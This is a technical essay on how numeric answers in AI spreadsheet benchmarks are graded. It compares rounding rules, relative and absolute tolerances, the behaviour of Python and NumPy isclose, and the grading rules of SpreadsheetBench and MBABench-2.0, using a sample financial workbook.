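With the three cells of 1.4, rounding each cell before adding gives 3, and adding before rounding gives 4. Either can be right. If a company bills each customer in whole cents, the model should round each invoice, because that is what the customer pays. If the figures only need to look tidy on a summary page, the model should add the full values and let the number format round the display. The two results can differ by as much as Calculations 1.1 allows, so a grader needs to know which method the task requires.

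In Hurst's example, two partners split a profit of £83 equally. Rounding each share gives £42, so the displayed shares add up to their displayed total, but that total is £84, a pound more than the profit. Hurst's solution is to round every share except the last, which is the profit minus the other shares, so one partner gets £42 and the other £41. Typing +1 into the total to hide a mismatch is worse, because the extra pound stays there when the inputs change.

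ROUND can also clean up the balance check. If A1 and A2 hold the two sides of the balance sheet, `=ROUND(A1-A2,2)` turns the binary residue into 0 but keeps any real difference of a cent or more. The rounding is visible in the formula and affects only the balance check and any cells that use it.

### "Set precision as displayed"

Excel's "Set precision as displayed" option replaces each stored number with the rounded number that its cell shows. Microsoft warns that the option affects every worksheet in the workbook and that users can't undo it to recover the lost digits.

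Microsoft's *CalculationProperties Class* reproduces an example from the Excel file-format standard in which two cells each store 10.005 and show $10.01. Their sum is normally $20.01, but with the "precision as displayed" option on, Excel adds the displayed values and gets $20.02. Excel must also save the displayed result in the file, so a grader that reads stored values will find rounded ones.

This can change results far from the rounded cell. Hurst describes exchange rates that need six decimal places but are in cells that show two. A rate of 1.234567 would become 1.23, which would change the value of a 1,000,000 payment by 4,567. Once the option is on, even changing a cell's format can alter the calculations. Hurst changes the decimals shown for a tax rate from two to none and then back to two, but the lost digits don't come back.

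In the sample workbook, the option could shift the revenue forecast by about $14,000, just as typing in the rounded growth rate would. The formulas would still look correct, and none would contain a ROUND function to explain the difference.

Microsoft's *Set rounding precision* suggests Excel's "Set precision as displayed" option as a way to prevent floating-point errors, but warns that it can make data less accurate over time. Hurst calls it one of Excel's most destructive options. Hurst's view seems closer to the truth for financial models, since ROUND can fix the same errors one cell at a time.

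A grader can detect the option by checking the workbook file for the setting `fullPrecision`, which is 0 when the option is on. This is worth doing before recalculating the workbook in another program, because an engine that ignores the option would calculate formulas at full precision from inputs that Excel had already rounded. GRID's developers, for example, write that they don't know exactly what the option does and are unlikely to support it soon.

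### The last digit of the expected value

Sometimes the expected value itself is rounded. If the reference workbook has a typed-in value per share of 41.89, the true value could be anything from 41.885 to 41.895. An exact comparison would fail a submission that calculates 41.8862, even though it is more accurate than the expected value.

The narrowest fair tolerance is half a unit in the last digit that the author kept:

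a = 0.5 × 10^(−d)

where d is the number of decimals in the expected value. Anything narrower would reject some correct answers. In the table below, the sample workbook's expected values are rounded as they might be on a summary page.

| Cell | Rounded expected value | Tolerance | Difference from correct full-precision answer | Difference from wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,213,467 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 4,467 |
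| Growth rate | 0.054 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 |
| Value per share | 41.89 | 0.005 | 0.0038 | 0.39 |
| Balance check | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 250 |

All four full-precision answers pass and all four wrong variants fail. The harmless variants also pass, because three match the rounded values exactly and the balance check's residue is well within 0.5. The rule also works when the expected value is zero, because the tolerance depends on the place of the last digit, not the size of the number.

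The grader needs d for each cell and can't reliably infer it from the stored value. Excel stores 41.90 as 41.9, and 48,213,000 could be exact or rounded to the nearest thousand. The number format is only a clue, since it describes the display and not what the author typed. It is safer to record the number of decimals next to each expected value, as XBRL does, with a separate mark for exact values. A benchmark can also state the precision in the question, as MBABench-2.0 does.

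A tolerance of half a unit may still be slightly too narrow. If the true value is exactly 41.885, binary arithmetic can make its distance from 41.89 come out just above 0.005. Adding the small allowance for binary arithmetic to it solves this.

A coarse expected value is harder to deal with. If the reference workbook gives revenue as $48.2 million, the tolerance is $50,000 and the total with the missing invoice passes. Narrowing the tolerance would reject the correct figure before the wrong one, because the correct figure is $13,467.38 from the expected value and the wrong figure of $48,209,000 is only $9,000 away. The grader needs an expected value with more digits.

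## SpreadsheetBench: rounding both numbers to two decimals

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns 912 questions from online Excel forums into tasks that a program can grade. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) contains 400 of these tasks, which spreadsheet specialists checked and corrected where necessary.

The grader rounds the submitted value x and the expected value e to two decimals, and passes the cell only if the results are equal:

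round(x, 2) = round(e, 2)

This description comes from *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, which used the benchmark's own comparison program in its experiments. Chi et al. and Wang et al. share a comparison program and give the same rule for it. A single mismatched cell fails the whole task, as in SpreadsheetBench 2.

The grader also rounds numbers stored as text, so the text "41.89" matches the number 41.8862. Other text has to match exactly. *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, a post by GPT for Work, which sells an Excel agent, describes a task that asked for a percentage followed by the words "WIN RATE". The agent wrote 67% and the reference workbook had 66.67%, so the cell failed, although 0.67 and 0.6667 would have matched as plain numbers.

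### Why this is not a tolerance

Rounding to two decimals sorts numbers into bins that are 0.01 wide. The bin for 0.01 runs from 0.005 to 0.015, and any two numbers inside it match. So 0.0051 and 0.0149 match although they are 0.0098 apart, while 0.0149 and 0.0151 don't match although they are only 0.0002 apart, because 0.0151 rounds to 0.02. An absolute tolerance of 0.005 rejects the first pair and accepts the second, and a tolerance of 0.01 accepts both.

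A closer answer can therefore fail while a more distant one passes. If rounding an input moves the sample workbook's value per share from 41.8862 to 41.8940, the cell passes because both numbers round to 41.89. If the value moves to 41.8840 instead, the error is less than a third as large, but the cell fails because 41.8840 rounds to 41.88.

If the expected value is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, a submitted value that is off by d (up to 0.01) fails with probability d / 0.01. An error of 0.0001 fails 1% of the time. If a task checks 50 cells and each has an independent error of this size, the task fails about 40% of the time.

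Dollar amounts in whole cents avoid this problem because each one is half a cent from either edge of its bin. Even in the worst case, the rounding errors from adding up 10,000 invoices reach an edge only if the total is above about $4.5 billion.

The program also rounds each date and time to the nearest day. As a result, 1 p.m. on Monday matches 11 a.m. on Tuesday, but 11:59 a.m. and 12:01 p.m. on the same Monday don't match.

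### Numbers on the edge of a bin

Numbers with three decimals that end in 5, such as 2.675, are on the edge between two bins. They are common in spreadsheets. Halving an odd number of cents produces one, and any interest rate that ends in half a percent is another, since Excel stores 4.5% as 0.045.

The two-decimal value a number rounds to then depends on how the number is stored in binary. Python stores 2.675 as 2.67499999999999982…, according to a reply on its bug tracker, so it rounds the number to 2.67. It rounds 2.6750000001 to 2.68, so the grader fails the cell even though the two numbers differ by only one ten-billionth.

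Ordinary formulas can cause the same failure. Suppose a reference workbook contains a typed growth rate of 0.055, and an agent calculates it with `=1055/1000-1`. The typed number is stored slightly too high and rounds to 0.06. The formula gives 0.05499999999999994, which rounds to 0.05. The cell fails because of a difference of about 6 × 10^−17, which is within even the tiny tolerance allowed for binary arithmetic.

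A correctly rounded answer can fail too. If the expected growth rate is 0.0546 and the agent types 5.5%, the grader rounds them to 0.05 and 0.06, which don't match.

### Python and Excel round differently

A double can store 0.125 (one eighth) exactly, so it is a true tie between 0.12 and 0.13. Python rounds ties to the even digit, a documented rule that Storchaka (2018) quotes in reply to a bug report, so it returns 0.12. Excel's ROUND function returns 0.13 because it rounds ties away from zero.

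The grader rounds both numbers the same way, so the difference between Python's and Excel's rounding only matters if Excel has already rounded one of them. Suppose the reference workbook contains `=ROUND(A1,2)`, which gives 0.13, and the agent leaves the cell at 0.125. Python rounds the agent's number to 0.12, and the cell fails.

Excel and Python also disagree on numbers that look like ties in decimal but are not stored as exact ties. For example, Microsoft says that `=ROUND(2.15, 1)` returns 2.2 in Excel. Python returns 2.1 because the stored value is slightly below 2.15. Excel's result is consistent with Kahan's finding that ROUND works on the displayed number.

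According to Microsoft's *PRB*, an old support article, the Round function in Excel's macro language (VBA) rounds ties to the even digit, unlike Excel's worksheet function. This could affect the expected values in SpreadsheetBench, because annotators produced them by applying solutions from the forums, which included both formulas and macros. The expected value for 0.125 could be 0.13 if the annotator used a formula, or 0.12 if they used a macro.

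A different rounding function wouldn't remove the edges. A user in the Python discussion proposed a replacement for round, but it still turned 4.395 into 4.39, where most people would expect 4.40. A tolerance also has edges, but they are always the same distance from the expected value.

### The sample workbook

| Cell | Values that match | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,213,467.375 to 48,213,467.385 | Fails | Fails |
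| Growth rate | 0.045 to 0.055 | Passes | Passes |
| Value per share | 41.885 to 41.895 | Passes | Fails |
| Balance check | −0.005 to 0.005 | Passes | Fails |

The rule passes a wrong growth rate of 0.0512 because it and the expected 0.0537 both round to 0.05. It also wrongly fails revenue typed to the whole dollar because the figure is 38 cents too low.

The growth rate can be 16% below or 2.4% above the expected value and still pass. Revenue must be accurate to about one part in ten billion. The rule is loose for rates and ratios and strict for large amounts because the bins are 0.01 wide whatever the cell measures.

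The rule barely checks very small numbers. A monthly interest rate of 0.4%, stored as 0.004, matches both 0 and −0.004, so a value with the wrong sign can pass. Above about 70 trillion, neighbouring doubles are more than 0.01 apart, so rounding to two decimals changes nothing and the rule becomes an exact comparison.

Whether a cell passes also depends on the unit. If the growth rate is stored in percentage points, as 5.37, the wrong value of 5.12 fails, but so does the harmless rounding to 5.4. If revenue is stored in millions, the total that leaves out the invoice passes, because it and the correct total both round to 48.21.

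Checking other cells may reveal a wrong rate. If next year's revenue is also graded, a growth rate of 0.0512 makes that forecast $120,533.67 too low, and the task fails. However, the forecast from the harmless rate of 0.054 also fails.

As another safeguard, the original benchmark has 2,729 test files for its 912 tasks, or about three per task, and annotators changed the data from one file to the next. Under the stricter of its two scores, a solution has to work on every file. If a wrong growth formula had an independent 50% chance of rounding to the expected value on each file, it would pass all three only one time in eight. The extra files also give a correct solution more chances to fail because its value falls on the wrong side of a rounding boundary.

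### Grader errors at scores above 90%

In 2024, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the best general language model they tested, scored about 18% on the full benchmark, even with partial credit. In 2026, several systems passed 90% on the verified set. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports 91.25% for GRID's agent. GPT for Work scored 92.5% and reported that the leader scored 94.25%.

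Grader errors matter more at these scores because a false failure requires a correct answer, and better systems produce more of them. Let p be the share of tasks that a system really solves and f the share of those that the grader wrongly fails. If there are no false passes, the share of recorded failures that are false is:

f × p / (1 − p + f × p)

If f is 2%, then 0.5% of the recorded failures are false for a system that solves 20% of the tasks, compared with about 28% for a system that solves 95%.

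False passes, by contrast, raise the weaker system's score more, because only wrong answers can falsely pass. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong workbooks, the weaker system gains four percentage points and the stronger one gains a quarter of a point. A loose rule therefore makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

These error rates are only illustrations. GPT for Work reviewed its 30 failures and called 19 debatable and 11 real errors. But the company was judging its own product, and the benchmark's team accepted only four of the 21 corrections it proposed. Most of the disputes it describes concern ambiguous instructions or faulty files. The company doesn't say how many failures, if any, came from the two-decimal rule.

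Four tasks are worth one percentage point on the verified set, and the leader was seven tasks ahead of GPT for Work. Chance can produce gaps of this size too. When Sigurðarson ran the same agent five times on 100 tasks, it passed 12 of them in some runs and failed them in others.

### When the expected value is wrong

Shortcut, which makes a spreadsheet agent, worked with the benchmark's original authors on the verified set. They started with all 912 tasks and removed 216 that they couldn't make reliable. They then revised 382 of the remaining 696, changing 375 instructions, 93 reference workbooks and 45 starting workbooks. Some tasks needed more than one kind of change. The original authors then removed another 296 tasks for being too easy, which left 400.

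Of the 696 tasks, 93 (about 13%) needed a corrected reference workbook. Shortcut doesn't say how many of those 93 are in the final set.

A wrong expected value should be corrected in the reference file, not accommodated with a wider tolerance. If the sample workbook's reference file had omitted the invoice, the expected revenue would have been 48,209,000. An agent that included the invoice would then fail, while one that also omitted it would pass. A tolerance wide enough to pass the correct figure would accept errors of more than $4,000. When the whole-dollar revenue figure fails, however, the reference file is already right and the grading rule needs to change.

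To find bad tasks, Shortcut ran its own agent on each one several times. If the agent kept giving the same answer and the grader kept rejecting it, reviewers looked at that task first. After the corrections, the agent solved 98.2% of the 400 tasks at least once in four attempts, which Shortcut takes as evidence that the tasks have unambiguous answers. The same agent's answers had helped determine which tasks to review, which weakens that evidence. Sigurðarson offers some outside support. Only three of the 400 tasks failed in every run GRID recorded, and Sigurðarson calls those three arguably defective.

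Looking for repeated rejections can reveal wrong reference files and overly strict rules, but not false passes, because a wrong answer that passes looks like a success. Shortcut's specialists reviewed every task, but someone would have to check the agent's finished workbook to find a growth rate of 0.0512 that the grader had accepted as a match for 0.0537.

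## A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand

A relative tolerance allows an error proportional to the cell's expected value, unlike SpreadsheetBench's two-decimal rule. At 0.0001, or one part in ten thousand, a cell that should contain 500 can be off by 0.05, and one that should contain 5 million can be off by 500.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents improve over a series of tasks, sets a tolerance for each numeric task, typically 0.0001 or less. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* reuses those tasks and describes the tolerance as relative, with a default of 0.0001.

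### Xin's audit of four answer checkers

Measuring a checker's mistakes normally means deciding by hand whether each answer it rejected was right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by starting with 4,990 correct answers to mathematics problems and changing them in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong. For example, rejecting a correct fraction with a full stop added after it is a false failure, and accepting a whole number that has been changed by one is a false pass. Xin tested four checkers with 43 kinds of change and collected 307,420 verdicts.

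Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a program from the AI company Hugging Face. The third tidied up the text of an answer and compared it with the text of the correct one. The fourth checked for identical text, then compared the numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and finally used algebra software to test whether the expressions were equivalent.

Acceptance of the harmless changes ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. A spreadsheet grader that reads stored numbers rarely has that problem, although a number stored as text can contain a stray space.

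The fourth checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the harmless variants, but it accepted every one that it managed to judge. Its weakness appeared only when Xin gave it answers that were wrong by one:

| Correct answer | Answers tested | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0% |
| 10,000 or more | 206 | 100% |

The overall rate was 16.0% of 1,287 answers because 16.0% of the test answers were 10,000 or more. A test set with only answers below 10,000 would have given 0%.

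The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer, whatever its size. But the checker that compared text also rejected about a quarter of the correct answers in which Xin had switched between fractions and decimals.

Xin audited mathematics answers, about 40% of them synthetic, and did not estimate how often real models make off-by-one errors. Xin also ran no training experiments, so the audit can't show how much a model would learn from these false passes. The threshold at 10,000 follows from the tolerance alone, so these limitations don't affect it.

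### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a submitted value is off by d. With a relative tolerance r and an expected value e, the cell passes if:

d ≤ r × |e|

Dividing both sides by r gives the size at which the error starts to pass:

|e| ≥ d / r

With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, an error of 1 is exactly at the limit when the expected value is 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000. With a tolerance of 1%, that value would be 100, and with 5% it would be 20.

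In the sample workbook, the missing invoice is for $4,467.38, which is within tolerance if revenue is at least $44,673,800. Revenue is $48,213,467.38, so the cell passes. If revenue had grown by 5.37% a year, it would have been about $43.4 million two years earlier, and omitting an invoice of the same size would have failed. A grader with this tolerance could therefore accept a mistake in one column of a model but not in another.

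A correctly rounded value always passes if the amount is large enough. Rounding to the cent changes a number by at most $0.005, which is within tolerance for amounts of $50 or more. The threshold is $5,000 for rounding to whole dollars and $5 million for rounding to thousands.

The sample workbook's value per share, $41.8862, is just below the $50 limit. The tolerance at that value is about 0.0042, so an answer of 41.89, which is off by 0.0038, passes. If the expected value were 41.8855, 41.89 would be off by 0.0045 and would fail, even though it is correctly rounded to the cent.

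A number correctly rounded to five significant digits is always within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01%. With four digits, this is guaranteed only if the first significant digit is 5 or more. Rounding 1.2345 to 1.234 or 1.235 changes it by 0.04%, which exceeds the tolerance, while rounding 9.8765 to 9.876 or 9.877 changes it by only 0.005%.

### What the tolerance allows in financial cells

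| Expected value | Largest difference that passes |
|---|---|
| $10 thousand | $1 |
| $10 million | $1,000 |
| $10 billion | $1 million |

A $1 error on $10 million is often harmless, unlike an off-by-one answer to a mathematics problem, but a tolerance of one part in ten thousand allows an error of $1,000. Rounding to the nearest dollar never changes a figure by more than 50 cents, whatever its size, so it doesn't require a wider tolerance for larger amounts. The extra tolerance mostly lets through mistakes such as missing invoices and duplicated payments, which, like rounding errors, don't grow in proportion to the total.

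Errors in rates grow with the amounts the rates are applied to. Even so, the revenue forecast calculated from the rounded growth rate fails because it is off by 0.028%, which exceeds the 0.01% tolerance.

| Cell | Difference allowed | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,821.35 | Passes | Passes |
| Growth rate | 0.00000537 | Fails | Fails |
| Value per share | 0.00419 | Passes | Fails |
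| Balance check | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The missing invoice passes because it is 0.0093% of revenue, while the growth rate typed from the display fails because it is 0.56% off. The two-decimal rule makes the opposite mistakes on these two cells.

A relative tolerance has one clear advantage over the two-decimal rule. Storing revenue in millions instead of dollars doesn't change whether a cell passes, because the error and the expected value shrink by the same factor.

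Grading a cell with a smaller value further down the model can also expose the missing invoice. If the company's profit should be $3 million, leaving out $4,467.38 makes the profit cell 0.15% too low, so it fails. This only helps if the grader checks profit and the invoice affects profit by its full amount.

Dates need more care because Excel stores them as a count of days since the start of 1900. The date 5 December 2026 is stored as 46,361, and one part in ten thousand of that is 4.6 days, so a grader that treats the date as an ordinary number accepts any date up to four days early or late. A wrong payment date can change an interest calculation, and the size of that mistake doesn't depend on how many days have passed since 1900.

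Temperature scales have the same difficulty because some have an arbitrary zero. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a grader that converts units, including Celsius and Kelvin, before applying a 5% tolerance. At 20°C, that tolerance allows an error of one degree if the grader compares values in Celsius, but almost 15 degrees if it compares them in kelvins.

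### The problem at zero

When the expected value is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact match. A program that divides the error by the expected value would also have to divide by zero, which it can avoid by multiplying the tolerance by the expected value instead.

Any percentage of zero is zero, so when the expected value is zero, a purely relative rule rejects the balance check's binary rounding error of 0.00000000745 as well as the real imbalance of $250. Raising the tolerance to 1% or 5% makes no difference.

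A relative tolerance can also be too strict when the expected value is small but not zero. Suppose the company has revenue of $48 million and its profit should be $2,000. If the agent rounds revenue to whole dollars, profit changes by 38 cents, but a tolerance of 0.0001 allows only 20 cents. The profit cell fails even though the rounding is tiny compared with revenue.

Some programs avoid division by zero by setting a minimum divisor. The grading instructions in *EvoSkill* (2026), a method for agents that discover reusable skills, divide the error by the expected value or by 10^−9, whichever is larger. This prevents the crash in the balance check, but the harmless variant still fails because its "relative" error is 7.45, or 745%.

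Other graders switch to an absolute tolerance at zero. The environmental-science grader accepts answers within 0.05 of zero if the expected value is zero. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) scores spreadsheets from SpreadsheetBench 2 with a relative tolerance of 1%, but allows an absolute difference of 0.01 when either value is zero. Both rules accept the balance check's harmless variant and reject the $250 imbalance.

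Because the spreadsheet rule switches to an absolute tolerance only at zero, it can reject a nearly correct answer and accept a much worse one. Suppose a monthly interest rate should be 0.4%, stored as 0.004. A submitted 0.0041 fails because it is 2.5% off, but a submitted 0 passes because the absolute tolerance applies and the difference of 0.004 is less than 0.01.

Python's developers considered a similar rule for the language's comparison function, but Barker (2015) rejected it in *PEP 485*, the function's design document. In an earlier mailing-list message, Barker described trying a tolerance that applied only at zero. The program then counted 10^−9 as close to 0 but not to 10^−12, even though 10^−12 is nearer to 10^−9 than 0 is.

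This can happen in a balance check because the reference workbook may also contain a residue. If the reference has 0.00000000745 and the agent's workbook has exactly 0, the relative error is 100%. The environmental-science rule would reject the agent's answer because the expected value isn't zero. The spreadsheet rule would accept it, but would still fail a submission whose residue was twice the reference's, because neither value is zero. An absolute tolerance that always applies avoids these failures.

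### Python takes the larger allowance

Ericson (2007), in *Combined absolute and relative tolerances revisited*, argues for using both tolerances in one test. An absolute tolerance works badly for large numbers and a relative one for small numbers, so a pair of values should pass if they are within either tolerance.

The function `isclose` in Python's *math* module does this. With a as the absolute tolerance, it tests whether:

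|x − e| ≤ max(r × max(|x|, |e|), a)

The default relative tolerance is 10^−9 and the default absolute tolerance is 0. With these settings, the balance check still fails at 0.00000000745. When e is 0, x passes only if |x| is at most a billionth of itself, which is false for any nonzero x. If the absolute tolerance a is set to 0.005, half a cent, the harmless variant passes and the $250 error still fails.

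Barker set the default absolute tolerance to zero because no single value suits every problem. A tolerance that is too wide can make tests pass when they shouldn't. With the zero default, comparing any nonzero number with zero fails, so the programmer notices and chooses a suitable tolerance.

That argument works well for a programmer who watches a test fail, but less well for a grader that processes thousands of workbooks, because the failure may appear in the results as a mistake by the AI agent. Whoever builds the grader has to test it on a zero-valued cell before using it.

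Python's function scales the relative tolerance to the larger of the two numbers, so it allows slightly larger errors above the expected value than below it. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and an expected value of 9,999, a submission of 10,000 passes because the allowance is exactly 1, but a submission of 9,998 fails because the larger number is then 9,999 and the allowance is only 0.9999.

At small tolerances this rarely matters. At 5%, an expected value of 100 accepts submissions from 95 to about 105.26.

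Barker notes that a test against a known value should scale the tolerance to that value. Python's `math.isclose` instead returns the same result whichever number comes first, because Barker wanted the behaviour least likely to surprise people. In grading, the expected number is known, so scaling the tolerance to that number alone is better.

### NumPy adds the allowances together

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function with the same name and a different formula:

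|x − e| ≤ a + r × |e|

The default relative tolerance is 10^−5 and the default absolute tolerance is 10^−8, or 0.00000001. The balance check's residue of 0.00000000745 is below the absolute tolerance, so it passes, but the $250 error fails.

The residue passes only because the company is fairly small. Doubles between about 67 million and 134 million are 0.0000000149 apart, so for a company with assets in that range, a binary error of one step would exceed NumPy's default tolerance and the balance check would fail.

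NumPy's `isclose` scales the relative tolerance to its second argument, so the order of the arguments matters. With a relative tolerance of 0.0001 and no absolute tolerance, `isclose(10000, 9999)` is false but `isclose(9999, 10000)` is true. A grader should therefore pass the submitted value first and the expected value second.

Adding the two tolerances can also allow larger errors than a grader's designer intended. For a value per share of 41.8862, with an absolute tolerance of 0.005 and a relative tolerance of 0.0001, Python allows the larger of 0.005 and about 0.0042, which is 0.005. NumPy allows their sum, about 0.0092. If an agent truncates the value to 41.88 instead of rounding it, the error of 0.0062 fails in Python and passes in NumPy.

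Barker criticises NumPy's approach for this doubling and for a more serious problem with small numbers, where the absolute tolerance can far exceed the relative one. NumPy's documentation warns about the second problem. With its default settings, NumPy treats 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close, although the second is twice the first.

| Rule | Allowed difference at zero | 0.00000000745 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
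| Relative tolerance only | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 1% relative, with a smallest divisor of 10^−9 | 0.00000000001 | Fails | Fails |
| Python's defaults | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| NumPy's defaults | 0.00000001 | Passes | Fails |
| 1% relative, or 0.01 if either value is zero | 0.01 | Passes | Fails |

Ericson also gives a simpler formula that uses one number, t, for both tolerances:

|x − e| ≤ t × max(1, |x|, |e|)

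With t at 0.0001, the balance check passes. But every cell smaller than 1 gets the same allowance of 0.0001, so the growth rate of 0.054, which is off by 0.0003, still fails. Ericson recommends separate absolute and relative tolerances when one value doesn't work well for both, and a workbook that mixes rates with dollar amounts is a good example.

### Setting the absolute tolerance from the cell's unit

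The absolute tolerance must cover binary rounding errors. A message in the mailing-list discussion of *PEP 485* quotes the programmer Dawson, who suggests basing the tolerance on the largest number in the subtraction. For doubles, this means multiplying that number by about 2.2 × 10^−16. On a balance sheet of $48.2 million, the tolerance is 0.0000000107, which covers one step of binary rounding error but not two.

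Financial modellers often round to a fixed number of decimals instead. FM magazine's *Excel modelling* recommends a check that rounds the difference between net assets and equity to five decimals and reports an error if the result isn't zero, so differences smaller than 0.000005 pass. This works for the sample workbook, but in a workbook recorded in dollars with more than about $34 billion on each side of the balance sheet, a rounding error in the last binary digit can trigger the check.

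Half a cent is a more natural limit for a dollar balance. Blais (2015), in *Beancount Precision & Tolerances*, explains that the accounting program Beancount sets each currency's limit at half a unit in the last decimal place the user typed. In one example, 10.22626 fund shares at $37.61 cost $384.6096386, while the bank records $384.61. The difference of about $0.0004 is within the $0.005 limit, so the transaction balances.

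Beancount works out its tolerance from the decimal places in a typed amount. A purchase of shares worth $383.9999805 therefore balances against a payment typed as 384.00 but not against one typed as 384, which has no decimal places. Excel doesn't store trailing zeros, so a spreadsheet grader can't set its tolerance this way.

For the sample workbook, the grader can instead allow half of the smallest unit that the summary page needs:

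| Cell | Smallest unit needed | Absolute tolerance | Size at which 0.0001 allows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| Growth rate | 0.1 percentage points | 0.0005 | 5 (a rate of 500%) |
| Value per share | $0.01 | 0.005 | $50 |
| Balance check | $0.01 | 0.005 | $50 |

The last column is the absolute tolerance divided by 0.0001. Python's formula uses the absolute tolerance for values below that size and the relative tolerance for values above it. The growth rate, the value per share and the balance check are all below the sizes in their rows, so the absolute tolerance applies to them. Their harmless variants pass and their wrong variants fail.

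Revenue is so large that the relative tolerance allows an error of $4,821.35, so the total with the missing invoice still passes. Adding an absolute tolerance can't fix this because the formula uses the larger of the two, so the relative tolerance has to shrink. At Python's default of 10^−9, it allows an error of about 5 cents on revenue, so the absolute tolerance of 50 cents applies. The whole-dollar figure then passes and the total with the missing invoice fails, which makes all eight verdicts in the sample workbook correct.

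A relative tolerance of 10^−9 is still about 450 times what is needed to cover binary rounding error in a sum of 10,000 invoices. On a total of $10 billion, it allows an error of $10. A grader could use a smaller tolerance, but a larger one needs a reason, such as a task that lets the agent round to a few significant digits.

Counts, dates without times, and numeric identifiers need no relative tolerance. An absolute tolerance of 0.5 accepts any floating-point error but rejects a number that is off by one. An employee count of 10,001 fails when the answer is 10,000, and so does a payment date that is a day late.

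The absolute tolerance also has to match the workbook's scale. If a model stores dollars in millions, half a cent is 0.000000005. A grader that still allows a difference of 0.01 when the expected value is zero would accept an imbalance of up to $10,000, so it would pass the sample workbook's $250 error, stored as 0.00025.

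## MBABench-2.0: grading at the precision each question asks for

An absolute tolerance of half the smallest unit that matters works for every cell of the sample workbook, but someone has to choose that unit for each cell. In MBABench-2.0, the unit depends on the precision each answer requires. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 101 tasks. An AI agent receives inputs and instructions, builds a financial model from scratch and enters its answers on a questions tab. A program compares them with the answers in the reference workbook.

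### Three ways to pass

An answer counts as correct if at least one of these is true:

1. It rounds to the expected value at the precision required for that answer.
2. It differs from the expected value by no more than one part in a million.
3. Both numbers are rounded, and they differ by one unit in the last decimal place.

A single wrong, missing or typed-in answer fails the accuracy criterion for the whole workbook.

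The rounding condition lets an agent leave extra digits in its answer. If a question asks for cents and the expected value is 41.89, an answer of 41.8862 passes. SpreadsheetBench also rounds, but always to two decimals. The condition also works when the expected value is 0, because an answer such as 0.00000000745 rounds to 0 at any sensible precision.

The one-in-a-million condition probably exists for large amounts. In some of the benchmark's models, a company's value depends on its cost of capital, which depends on the company's value. The agent has to start from a guess and recalculate until the two agree, so two correct workbooks can differ by a few dollars. On a valuation of $80 million, the condition allows a difference of $80.

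For answers in whole dollars, this allowance exceeds half a dollar once the amount is above $500,000. On the sample workbook's revenue it is $48.21, so a total that omits a $40 invoice would pass, but one that omits the $4,467.38 invoice fails.

The program also accepts a percentage written as a fraction. It accepts a cost with either sign, because modellers disagree about whether to show costs as negative numbers, but this can hide a mistake. One agent recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, and a question about the size of that payment alone wouldn't reveal the error. A question about the cash balance would, because the program checks the sign of balances and net figures. It never accepts a different scale, such as thousands instead of millions.

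### One unit in the last decimal place

The one-unit condition accepts nearly equal values on either side of a rounding boundary, such as growth rates of 5.3499% and 5.3501%, which round to 5.3% and 5.4%. It also accepts 41.88 when an agent has truncated a value per share of 41.8862.

If the expected answer is 5.4%, the rounded answers 5.3%, 5.4% and 5.5% all pass. A rate that rounds to 5.4% can be as high as 5.45%, and one that rounds to 5.3% can be as low as 5.25%, so the underlying values can be almost 0.2 percentage points apart. (XBRL's overlap test gives the same result, since the ranges for 5.3% and 5.4% touch at 5.35%.)

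In the sample workbook, the full-precision rate is 5.37%. An agent could calculate 5.54%, round it to 5.5% and pass. The same error would make next year's revenue about $82,000 too high.

If both answers are rounded to a unit q, an error smaller than q always passes and an error larger than 2q always fails. Between those limits, the result depends on where the two values fall relative to the rounding boundaries.

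As worded, the one-unit condition applies only if the agent has rounded its answer. An agent that keeps full precision gets less room. With an expected answer of 5.4%, the results are:

| Rate the agent calculates | Left unrounded | Rounded to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.12% | Fails | Fails (5.1%) |
| 5.26% | Fails | Passes (5.3%) |
| 5.36% | Passes | Passes (5.4%) |
| 5.46% | Fails | Passes (5.5%) |
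| 5.56% | Fails | Fails (5.6%) |

An agent that calculates 5.46% would pass by rounding it to 5.5%, even though rounding moves the answer further from 5.4%. A grader can avoid this by rounding both numbers itself and counting the units between them. It should count them as whole numbers, because 5.4 − 5.3 is slightly above 0.1 in binary arithmetic.

Expected values that are counts need to be marked as exact, as XBRL does with INF. One agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. If a question asked for the number of payments, a program that treated every whole number as rounded would accept 45. The rule as worded doesn't allow this, because a count isn't a rounded value, but a program can't determine from the number 46 alone that it is a count.

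### The sample workbook at four precisions

Suppose the questions ask for revenue in whole dollars, the growth rate to 0.1%, the value per share in cents and the balance check in whole dollars. Leaving aside the benchmark's ban on typed-in results, the rounded answers are:

| Cell | Expected | Harmless variant | Wrong variant | Error of the wrong variant, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,213,467 | 48,213,467 | 48,209,000 | 4,467 |
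| Growth rate | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3 |
| Value per share | 41.89 | 41.89 | 41.50 | 39 |
| Balance check | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

All four harmless variants pass and all four wrong ones fail. The growth rate has the smallest margin. Its wrong variant is three units away from the expected answer, and the rule allows a difference of one unit.

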